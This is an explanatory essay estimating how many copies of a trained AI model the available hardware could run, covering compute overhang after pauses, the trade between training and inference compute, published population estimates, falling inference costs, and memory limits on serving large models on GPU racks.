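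The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to more urgent work, and significant progress didn't resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers gradually became able to get them. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and very fast progress followed for two years. But the record never quite returned to its old trend, and it soon stalled again. It also had little economic importance, and somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier if more money had been at stake.

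Other candidates were weaker. Progress in fibre-optic cables paused and then returned to its trend, but the cause was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once and most earlier ones had needed only one. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while its industry kept improving, yet Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheaper. The LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* also covered the US navy between the world wars, but the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

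AI Impacts suggested several reasons for the lack of precedents. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. The US National Academy of Sciences stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and when scientists resumed them they had to follow strict new guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and researchers, who may not return when it ends. It also reduces demand for the banned technology's inputs, which may then improve more slowly. AI Impacts concluded that an overhang after a pause is plausible but shouldn't be expected by default. The historical record is probably weak evidence either way, since few technologies have been paused from outside while their most important input improved quickly.

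The point about inputs also weakens the software-limited half of Shulman and Sandberg's argument. In 2010 most buyers wanted processors for something other than AI, so it was reasonable to expect hardware to keep improving even if AI made no progress. AI is now one of the main markets for graphics processors, and the only one for Google's TPUs. If AI stalled for decades because researchers lacked ideas, chipmakers would lose some of their best customers, and the hardware surplus would probably grow more slowly than Moore's law implies.

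Anthropic recently took a much more modest step than a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly meant to improve security and alignment.

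Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the 42-day delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, the estimate is weak evidence about what would happen after a general halt, even though the small effect may look like the result of an overhang.

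Lifland's group expects a larger effect from a waiting period, in which a company doesn't use a new model for AI research until some time after it is ready. Waiting 14 days with every new model throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The effect is larger probably mainly because the wait applies to every model and slows the research itself, whereas the pretraining delay happens once.

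### Which branch AI development has followed

The history of language models looks much more like a case of limited hardware than of limited software. Developers have trained their leading models on about as much hardware as they could afford, and have generally obtained more for each new generation. If software had been the bottleneck, the best models would have used only a small part of the hardware their developers could buy, and a team with an old computer cluster and a new idea could have overtaken everyone else.

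The timing also fits, since models with human-level skills in many areas have arrived well before 2040, the date Sandberg used as an example of when processors as powerful as a brain would be cheap. They have also arrived gradually. Amodei describes AI as passing human abilities in "domain after domain", which is closer to the soft start Shulman and Sandberg predicted for an early arrival than to a sudden breakthrough.

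The match isn't perfect, because hardware and algorithms both improved throughout this period. Developers also became able to afford larger models, since success with smaller ones persuaded investors to pay for them. More money was available for AI than was being spent, and companies drew on it long before their models could do everything a person can, as one would expect from the reading group's objection to Bostrom.

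Even if the first fully human-level AI arrives early, with hardware as the bottleneck, its developer could run many copies almost immediately. Shulman and Sandberg's argument may seem to imply otherwise, but it assumes that making a mind and running it need similar amounts of hardware. This was a natural assumption in 2010, when people could imagine programmers writing an AI by hand and needing a huge computer only to run it. It doesn't hold for language models, because, as Hippke noted in 2020, creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing than running one. A company can therefore spend all it can afford on training and still have far more hardware than one copy needs when training ends.

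## How training compute compares with the compute to run a copy

For a language model, two numbers give a first estimate of how many copies the training hardware could run. They are N, the number of active parameters, and D, the number of tokens in the training data. (This N is not the number of copies in the formula N = a × H / h.)

When a model writes a token, it performs about two operations for each active parameter, or 2N. A token of training data costs more. The computer first runs the model forwards on it, again for 2N operations, to see how well the model predicts the text. It then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations. This makes 6N per training token, three times the cost of a token of output, the same ratio as in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Training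 on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and

6ND / 2N = 3D

The compute used to train a model, whatever its size, is enough to generate about three tokens with that model for every token of training data.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V3, its open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and each token of output takes 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. The training compute could therefore generate about 44 trillion tokens.

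A copy that writes 35 tokens a second without stopping produces about 1.1 billion tokens a year, so 44 trillion tokens is the output of 40,000 copies running for a year, or 480,000 copies running for a month. If DeepSeek's machines needed two months for the training and worked at the same rate afterwards, they could run about 240,000 copies at once, for as long as the company kept the machines running.

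### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only training on a fixed body of text. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes compute, but they don't count towards D. In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding this training so fast that they said they could keep up the pace for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). A model with a lot of reinforcement learning took more than 6ND operations to train, so its training compute could generate more than 3D tokens.

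Counting experiments also raises the estimate. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the company had much more hardware than its final training runs needed.

Long texts raise the compute needed to run a copy, because the figure of 2N ignores the part of the work that grows with the text. The size of this effect depends on the model's design. In September 2026 Epoch AI measured how long four leading models take to start answering as the prompt gets longer. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the delay grows with the square of the prompt's length for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. With quadratic growth, a prompt ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to read. A copy that spends weeks on one large project could therefore need much more compute per token than a copy that answers short questions.

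Limited memory bandwidth also means that chips do less useful arithmetic when generating text than when training. If they reached 40% of their maximum speed in training but only 10% (an invented figure) in generation, DeepSeek's machines would produce 11 trillion tokens in the time they took to train the model, instead of 44 trillion. Epoch AI began rating chips for inference by their memory and their connections to other chips, as well as by FLOP/s, in an index listed in its *Our latest work*. The result of 3D is best treated as right to within a factor of about ten.

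### Karnofsky's 300 million

Holden Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies, published in 2022, uses no token counts. It divides the operations needed to train a human-level AI by the rate at which one copy would use them:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that forecasts AI from "biological anchors", such as the amount of computation a human brain performs. He explains his choices in a footnote on Cold Takes. The figure for running a copy, 10^14 FLOP/s, is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, though well within her range of uncertainty. Bostrom had earlier used the same figure for one mind. The training figure, 10^30 FLOP, is about ten times what Cotra expected developers to have available in 2036, the date Karnofsky assumed for human-level AI. He chose figures for an early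 arrival, and thought Cotra's central assumptions would have given even more copies.

He compared the result to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and saw it as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

The number of copies depends heavily on the size of the training run. The largest run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1/2,000 of Karnofsky's figure. At 10^14 FLOP/s per mind, that is enough compute to run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of one large technology company.

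"Known" matters here because many developers no longer publish enough to calculate the compute directly. Several entries in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* are estimates for this reason. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed about 10^27 FLOP for two 2026 models, Anthropic's Mythos and one called Spud. The guess assumes three months of training on a cluster with a peak speed of 4 × 10^20 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed. If the guess is right, the record has doubled, and so has the number of copy-years.

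Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the compute used to train leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training compute would grow from Grok 4's level to 10^30 in a little under five years, around 2030 and well before Karnofsky's date. But training costs have also risen 3.5-fold a year, which would multiply them by nearly 400 over the same period.

### When the model grows with the training run

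Applying Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP/s to every training run assumes that models trained with more compute don't need more compute to run. But developers have often used some of the extra training compute to train a larger model, which needs more compute per token.

In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden (2023) allowed for this with a rule from DeepMind's work on the Chinchilla model. Under this rule, a developer gets the best model for a given amount of training compute by using about 20 tokens of data per parameter. With D = 20N, training takes 120N² operations. A model ten times as large then needs a hundred times as much compute to train, but only ten times as much to run each copy. The training compute is therefore enough to run ten times as many copies, where Karnofsky's method would give a hundred times as many.

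The table compares the two methods, with each copy in the right-hand column writing 35 tokens a second.

| Training run (FLOP) | Copy-years at 10^14 FLOP/s per copy | Copy-years if the model follows the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4's total) | 160,000 | 110,000 |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| 10^28 | 3.2 million | 500,000 |
| 10^30 (Karnofsky's assumption) | 320 million | 5 million |

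The methods nearly agree for a training run of Grok 4's size but differ by a factor of more than 60 for Karnofsky's. A Chinchilla-style model trained with 10^30 FLOP would have about 90 trillion active parameters, and running one copy would take 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The left-hand column would be more accurate if a much smaller model could do a person's work after being trained with that much compute.

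Actual models tend to fall in between. DeepSeek-V3 had 400 training tokens per active parameter, 20 times the Chinchilla figure. Developers train smaller models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends because smaller models take less compute to run. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio, every number in the right-hand column would be about 4.5 times higher, and a training run of 10^30 would give about 22 million copy-years.

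Amodei wrote that the millions of instances he describes match the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. This is plausible on either method. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 10^28 in 2027. A cluster that completes such a run in three months could then run between 2 million and 13 million copies at once.

Finnveden also used the ratio to argue that the world can always run a lot of copies of any model it can afford to train. If the model took an enormous training run, the cluster that trained it can run many copies. If the run was small, it occupied only a small part of the world's chips, and the other chips can run copies instead. (This second half answers the case of the developer whose machines are all full but who owns only 1% of the world's hardware.)

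The least favourable case is a training run that takes every chip the world is willing to use for AI. Finnveden estimated that the world's graphics processors and TPUs could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second in 2023, and supposed that a quarter of them spent a year training one model. Under the Chinchilla rule, that model would have about 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens a second, enough to run about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Finnveden thought a quarter was probably too high, since many processors lack the memory to run such a model efficiently. Even so, 500,000 copies is far more than the number of human AI researchers.

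Finnveden concluded from this that if a token from some model were as useful as a second of a researcher's thought, the model could do more AI research than all humans together. AI should therefore overtake humans at research while each token is still much less useful than that. The early advantage would come from quantity, as models think at great length, split problems into small parts, or generate many solutions and choose the best.

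### Davidson's 10 trillion

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, reached a much larger number than Karnofsky. He modelled artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess was that training it would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that running it would take 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, the training compute would be enough for about 3 trillion copy-years. With further assumptions, Davidson concluded that there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time somebody trained the first one.

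Nobody is likely to perform 10^36 operations to train a model, because algorithms have improved since 2020 and will keep improving. But better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run a model, and if they reduce training and running compute by the same factor, the ratio between the two stays the same.

Davidson expected developers to use the spare compute before AGI, to get more out of models that were not yet good enough, so he didn't expect 10 trillion AGIs to appear on one day. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer might therefore do a training run ten times too small for AGI and make up for it by giving the model 100 times as long to think.

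In one of Davidson's examples, a developer stops training at 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of the training requirement. The developer then runs the resulting model on enough hardware for 100 billion true AGIs and gets the output of perhaps 1 billion. Davidson thought substituting runtime compute for training compute in this way could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and it brought his forecast forward by about five years.

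This repeats the reading group's objection to Bostrom, with inference compute in place of extra machines. In Davidson's example, some of the surplus would remain, and a population with the output of a billion AGIs would still be overwhelming. But the first human-level work would take far more compute than the simple ratio implies.

He also wrote that if training AGI takes less than about 10^28 FLOP, there may be too few copies to speed up AI research much. At his estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s per copy, a run of that size uses enough compute for about 32,000 copy-years, and a run like Grok 4's enough for only 1,600. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about an earlier draft, Davidson used the phrase "swimming in runtime compute" for a world that still has no AGI by about 2035. He estimated that there would then be enough hardware to run hundreds of millions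 of copies of the best existing AI. This fits Shulman and Sandberg's argument that a later arrival means a larger population.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Davidson's substitution is one case of a more general trade-off. Developers can often reach the same performance by using more compute for training and less for each use of the model, or the reverse. Epoch AI cites 2023 measurements by Villalobos and Atkinson for several techniques. Training a smaller model on extra data can cut the compute needed to run it by up to a factor of 5, but multiplies the training compute by up to 16. Generating many answers and keeping a good one works in the opposite direction. If answers are easy to check, as with a program that has automatic tests, up to a million times as much inference can replace a thousandfold increase in training. If answers are hard to check, inference can replace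 at most a tenfold increase in training, and this takes about 28 times as much inference. As a rule of thumb, each technique can reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by slightly more than a factor of ten.

Epoch AI used this tradeoff to predict how companies would divide their compute between training and inference. Suppose a company expects to use 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 units to serve its customers. If it instead used 10 units for training, it could serve its customers with 10 units, and the total would fall from 101 units to 20. Using more or less than 10 units for training would raise the total. If multiplying training compute by some factor divides inference compute by the same factor, the total is lowest when the two are equal.

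The result doesn't change much if the trade is uneven. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the company divide inference compute by 10^α. If T is training compute and I is inference compute, the total is smallest when βT = αI, so training should get α/(α + β) of the total. For example, if a tenfold increase in training compute saves a hundredfold in inference compute, training should get two thirds. The best split would be ten to one only if α and β differed by a factor of ten, and Epoch AI found no evidence of a trade that uneven.

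A rough check used Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of that period were trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and the compute for one such training run could have generated three times that many, or 30 trillion. OpenAI was generating that many tokens for its customers in ten months.

This partly supports the surplus premise, because a company that follows the cheapest plan will always have enough hardware to run many copies of a model when it finishes training it. But it bought or rented that hardware to serve customers, so the machines will not be idle.

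Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that trading training compute against the compute to run a model often works over only a few orders of magnitude, after which each further reduction in one requires larger and larger increases in the other. For example, a model from 2019 could not reach the level of an expert physicist even if it generated text for a century.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a measured example using GPQA-diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. To score 70%, models with a given amount of training compute needed 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. If both groups followed the Chinchilla rule, the smaller run's training compute could also generate only about a third as many tokens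 as the larger run's. It could therefore do only about 1/45 as much work at the same standard. A developer that reaches an ability early, by letting a model from a small training run think for longer, has a far smaller workforce at that level than one that waits for a larger run.

### Models that reason before answering

AI models now normally reach their best results by writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Each token still takes about 2N operations, plus those needed to process the preceding text, and the compute used for training is still enough to generate about 3D tokens. But a task may now take thousands or millions of tokens, so the same compute covers fewer tasks.

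A comment on Finnveden's post reports how many tokens a leading system used on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real programs. The median fix used 2.6 million tokens, and the most demanding tenth used more than 11.8 million each. DeepSeek-V3's 44 trillion tokens would be enough for about 17 million median fixes, or fewer than 4 million of the demanding ones.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises and partly disputes his argument. Ord compared two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, whereas a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain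 from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Developers would then have to rely on longer thinking, which costs money every time somebody uses the model, while a company pays for training only once.

Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs account for much of the improvement, but puts little weight on the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the charts have few data points, and better reinforcement learning methods have probably changed the slope since then.

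*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that if performance comes to depend on heavy use of compute at run time (inference), each copy will need more compute and a developer will be able to serve fewer copies at once. The first human-level systems might also be very expensive, since the best system could use many orders of magnitude more compute than weaker ones.

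Ryan Greenblatt put a number on this in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He supposed that the first AI to match top human experts arrives in about three years and costs ten times as much as the experts do. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on compute when he wrote, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years. The rest of the calculation is short:

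- $15 million ÷ $300 an hour for a human expert = 50,000
- 50,000 ÷ 10, because the AI costs ten times as much = 5,000
- 5,000 × 4, because an AI can work about four times as many hours = 20,000 human equivalents

This is about 15,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's population. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 million an hour. Under Greenblatt's other assumptions, that would pay for about 6,000 human equivalents only if Anthropic used its compute for nothing else.

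The factor of ten is a guess, and the number of human equivalents changes in proportion to it. If an AI cost a tenth as much as an expert, the same budget would give 2 million human equivalents. Greenblatt also noted that a developer might not want to run its AI at the highest level if less thinking per task let the AI complete many more tasks of nearly the same value.

A later commenter on Finnveden's post thought that o1 and similar models had weakened its prediction of "lots of mediocre thinking", because more inference can produce better thinking as well as more of it. Finnveden replied that a long chain of ordinary steps may still be a collection of mediocre thoughts, even if a user sees only one very clever answer. Either way, the tokens used to produce that answer can't also be used to run a second worker.

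### How quickly the cost falls

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems, fell by about a factor of three in eight months. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, on a high reasoning setting, used about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. By December, GPT-5.2 reached it on its low setting with about 5 million tokens. The cost fell less than the token count because the newer model's tokens were more expensive.

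Running costs fall for several reasons. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning, which is called distillation, and run the small model instead. They have also found ways to compress the KV cache and do less computation per token. They can train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. New chips also do more arithmetic per dollar.

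Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses a large set of current and historical prices for running benchmarks, found the same range for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It also attributes much of the recent progress on benchmarks to the use of more expensive models. The best performance can therefore stay expensive even as the price of matching last year's best falls.

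Epoch AI also gives a much wider range, from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the level of performance. The range comes from earlier work that did not account for reasoning models, and Epoch AI now considers it less suitable evidence.

If costs fall 10-fold a year, a task that an AI can do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. In Greenblatt's example, if spending on compute still tripled each year, a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in costs would make the population grow 15- to 30-fold a year. It would go from 20,000 to a million in 14 to 17 months and reach Karnofsky's 300 million after about three years.

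It might take longer, for several reasons. Small models trained to imitate large ones do particularly well on benchmarks and tend to be less reliable elsewhere, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real one. A model can also be too small to do long, varied tasks well, however well its developer trains it. And part of the fall in price may come from competition between companies, which makes copies cheaper for customers without letting a chip run more of them. Greenblatt cites figures suggesting that hardware performance for the same money improves by perhaps 1.3 to 1.5 times a year, which would leave a factor of 3 to 8 for better software and lower profit margins together.

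Greenblatt expected a faster change than these trends suggest, because the AIs would speed up research into efficiency. His example was GPT-4o mini, which was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and perhaps about as capable, roughly a year and a half later. That is about a 20-fold fall in price per year, though he chose the example because it was striking. If the population grew 50-fold a year, it would pass a million after one year. In a later comment, he said the period of scarcity might last three months or less.

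He didn't think a short delay would make the early scarcity irrelevant. Suppose a developer could at first afford a few thousand expert-level AIs, at ten times the cost of human experts. Once the price had fallen, it could spend the same amount per worker on AIs substantially better than any human expert.

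## The size of a model and the machines needed to run it

Sotala's botnet estimate and Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies both come from dividing one amount of computation by another. Neither accounts for whether the machines have enough memory to hold the mind, which often determines whether a copy of a language model can run at all.

Too little memory can slow a model much more than too little processing power, because the machine has to fetch weights from a slower source for every token. For example, Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, uses 104 billion of them for each token, or about 52 GB at 4 bits per weight. A storage drive that reads 10 GB a second would take about five seconds to supply them, so the model would write about nine words a minute.

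Memory capacity can also limit what a chip can run, though engineers usually ask whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth is the limit. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, point out that a chip can have plenty of both to spare and still be unable to take on another task because its memory is full. They calculated how much memory various AI agents would need if they ran on a model with 70 billion weights, which is small by current standards. For most kinds of agent, the total exceeded the capacity of one Nvidia B200 chip. Adding chips provides enough memory but leaves most of their arithmetic capacity idle.

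### Storing each weight in fewer bits

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of weights multiplied by the bits used for each. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Rounding the weights so that each uses fewer bits is called quantization.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so simple rounding would lose a lot of detail. MXFP4, the format Moonshot AI chose for Kimi K3, divides the weights into groups of 32 and stores a scale factor with each group. The scale factor adjusts the range of the 16 values to fit the size of the weights in that group. Each 8-bit scale factor adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

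At exactly 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 1,400 GB. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, downloaded the model and measured 1,560.94 GB. The scale factors explain nearly 90 GB of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from parts that Moonshot left uncompressed. *Kimi K3*, a page by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the attention layers and the image-processing part among these.

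Rounding usually makes a model somewhat worse, and rounding to 4 bits does more damage than rounding to 8. Moonshot reduced the damage by applying the rounding during the later stages of training, so that the weights could adjust to it. Going from 16 bits to 4 lets the same memory hold four times as many weights, but a developer can do this only once. Zhao and Liu doubt that weights can be rounded to many fewer bits than this, and think that even unusual methods may only reach 2.

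### How large current models are

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so the sizes of these models are public. One of the largest is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page gives the same total. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, which changes the values of the weights but not their number.

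| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Approximate size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB (as measured for Kimi K3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB at 4 bits |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB at 4 bits |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 750 GB at 8 bits |

The DeepSeek figures come from *AgentX*, a set of speed tests for AI chips (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), except for the size of the weights, which is the parameter count multiplied by 4 bits. SemiAnalysis bases its total for GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on the published files of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model. Z.ai gave the figure of 40 billion active parameters for an earlier model in the same family.

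GLM-5.3 has about a quarter fewer parameters than Kimi K2.6 but takes up 50% more space, because its developer's page, *GLM-5.3*, offers the weights at 8 bits each. Parameter count is also a poor guide to ability. In August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 the same overall score as Kimi K3, which has nearly four times as many parameters.

The companies behind the leading closed models, such as Claude and GPT, don't disclose the models' sizes. Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in the same range as Kimi K3, but don't explain how they know. Epoch AI guessed at GPT-5.5's size from its price. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. If half of OpenAI's price is profit and Moonshot sells close to cost, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run, and is probably a good deal larger than a trillion parameters. The estimate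 depends on the guessed profit margins, and a model can also be expensive to run for reasons other than size.

### How one rack serves many users

Epoch AI worked out how a rack of 72 GB200 chips would run Kimi K2.6. The rack has 13.4 TB of memory and performs 7.2 × 10^17 4-bit operations a second. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000 tokens.

The rack first processes the prompt. It fetches the weights once, which takes 0.87 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user.

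To write the answer, the machine fetches the weights 1,000 times, which takes 0.87 seconds. The arithmetic for one user's whole answer takes half a millisecond or less, so with a single user the processors would be idle nearly all the time.

Engineers avoid this waste by serving users in batches. Once a weight reaches a processor, the processor can apply it to several hundred users' texts before fetching the next. Each pass through the weights produces one token for every user in the batch. An extra user adds only some arithmetic and the time to read their own KV cache, which is about half a millisecond over the whole answer.

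(With very few users, the rack can skip some of the weights, because each token passes through only a few of the model's experts. Once there are about 100 users, their tokens between them need nearly all the experts.)

The rack can also read new prompts while it writes answers to earlier ones, since reading mostly uses arithmetic and writing mostly uses bandwidth. The time for one round, in which every user in a batch of B gets a complete answer, is then whichever of these is longer:

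- moving data: 869 + 0.5B milliseconds
- arithmetic: 1.5B milliseconds

The two are equal when B is about 870. The table applies these formulas to batches of different sizes.

| Users | Time for one round | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,740 | 2.6 s | 667,000 | 380 |
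| 10,000 | 15 s | 667,000 | 67 |

Going from one user to 100 makes each of them only about 5% slower, and the rack produces nearly 100 times as much text. Above 870 users, the processors are always busy and total output stops rising. The rack can still accept more users, but they share the same output, so 870 is not the largest number of copies it can run. (The exact figure is uncertain. Epoch AI also gives 0.3 milliseconds for the arithmetic of writing an answer, where the formula uses 0.5, and with the lower number the limit would be nearly 1,100 users.)

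Output stops rising at a smaller number of users when prompts are longer, because the arithmetic needed to read a prompt grows faster than the prompt's length. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, it stops rising at about 130 users.

Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, and found that chips reached about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their bandwidth. Each token was also delayed by about 5 milliseconds. That delay alone would limit a single user to 200 tokens a second, compared with 1,150 in the table. It also makes larger batches more worthwhile, because all the users in a batch share the delay.

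Speculative decoding makes up for some of the lost speed. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If several are right, the large model has produced several tokens for one reading of its weights. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that this raised the speed for a single user of Kimi K3 from 118 to 370 tokens a second on sixteen GB300 chips. The method works better for predictable text. Each pass yielded about 4.7 tokens for code and 2.6 for creative writing.

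Epoch AI estimates that one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 can generate about 400,000 tokens a second for users with 8,000-token prompts, after accounting for speculative decoding and measured inefficiencies. That is enough to run about 11,000 instances of the model at 35 tokens a second each.

### The smallest machine and an efficient one

A model can run on much less than a rack. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* guide lists eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips or four of the newer B300s. Kimi K3 needs more. Eight B200 chips, the usual number in one server, have 1,536 GB of memory. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) calculates that the weights are about 25 GB too large for this. That is less than 2% of the model, but the owner of such a server needs a second one, for a total of 16 chips. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB, which is enough for the weights with about 743 GB to spare.

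Older chips can also run the model, but more of them are needed. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how one user ran it on two servers with 16 H200s in total. Each chip held about 103 GB of weights in its 141 GB of memory. Hyperstack used 32 H100s.

These are minimum requirements, and a company with many customers would want far more. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for Kimi K3, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* guide advises using several machines for "real production traffic". One reason is that each separate server needs its own set of weights. Suppose a company has 72 GB300 chips with 20.7 TB of memory in total. If it runs them as nine servers, nine sets of Kimi K3's weights take up 14 TB and leave 6.7 TB for KV caches. If it connects them as one machine, it needs only one set of weights and has 19.1 TB left for KV caches, nearly three times as much.

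Tests by Quilici and colleagues show a similar effect. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on two servers with eight chips each. The B300 server has 50% more memory than the B200 server, but it could hold KV caches for 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million on the B200. The weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all the extra memory was available for caches.

Connecting more chips adds overhead because they have to exchange results while producing each token. According to vLLM, engineers can split every layer of the model across the chips, which gives each user fast answers but leaves less effective room for caches. They can also place different experts on different chips, which lets the machine serve more users, though the network between the chips may slow each answer. An owner who wants many copies would therefore choose the second option over the first, unlike one who wants a few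 fast copies.

### What the next copy costs

The first copy of a large model is expensive to run because it needs a machine that can hold all the weights. Spheron charges $46.72 an hour, or about $34,000 a month, for eight B300s, the smallest machine it recommends for Kimi K3. Running only one instance on it still costs the full amount.

After the first instance, each additional one costs very little until the machine is full. In tests by Quilici and colleagues, a server with eight B300s ran 384 coding agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro before their texts outgrew the space for KV caches. At Spheron's price of $46.72 an hour for the server, each agent would cost about 12 cents an hour. Once the server is full, the owner can accept slower work or rent another server at the same price, with room for hundreds more agents. The cost of copying therefore rises in large steps, each time another server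 is rented.

The number of copies a machine can hold in memory between two steps depends on how much text each copy is working on. After loading the weights of Kimi K2.6, a GB200 rack has about 12.9 TB of memory left. This is enough for the KV caches of 46,000 copies working on 8,000 tokens each (0.28 GB per copy), but only about 2,900 copies working on 128,000 tokens each (4.5 GB per copy).

Speed further limits how many instances a rack can run. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips generate about one-fortieth as many tokens when prompts are 128,000 tokens long as when they are 8,000, mainly because of the arithmetic needed to process the prompts. At 35 tokens a second per instance, a rack would run about 300 instances with the longer prompts, instead of 11,000.

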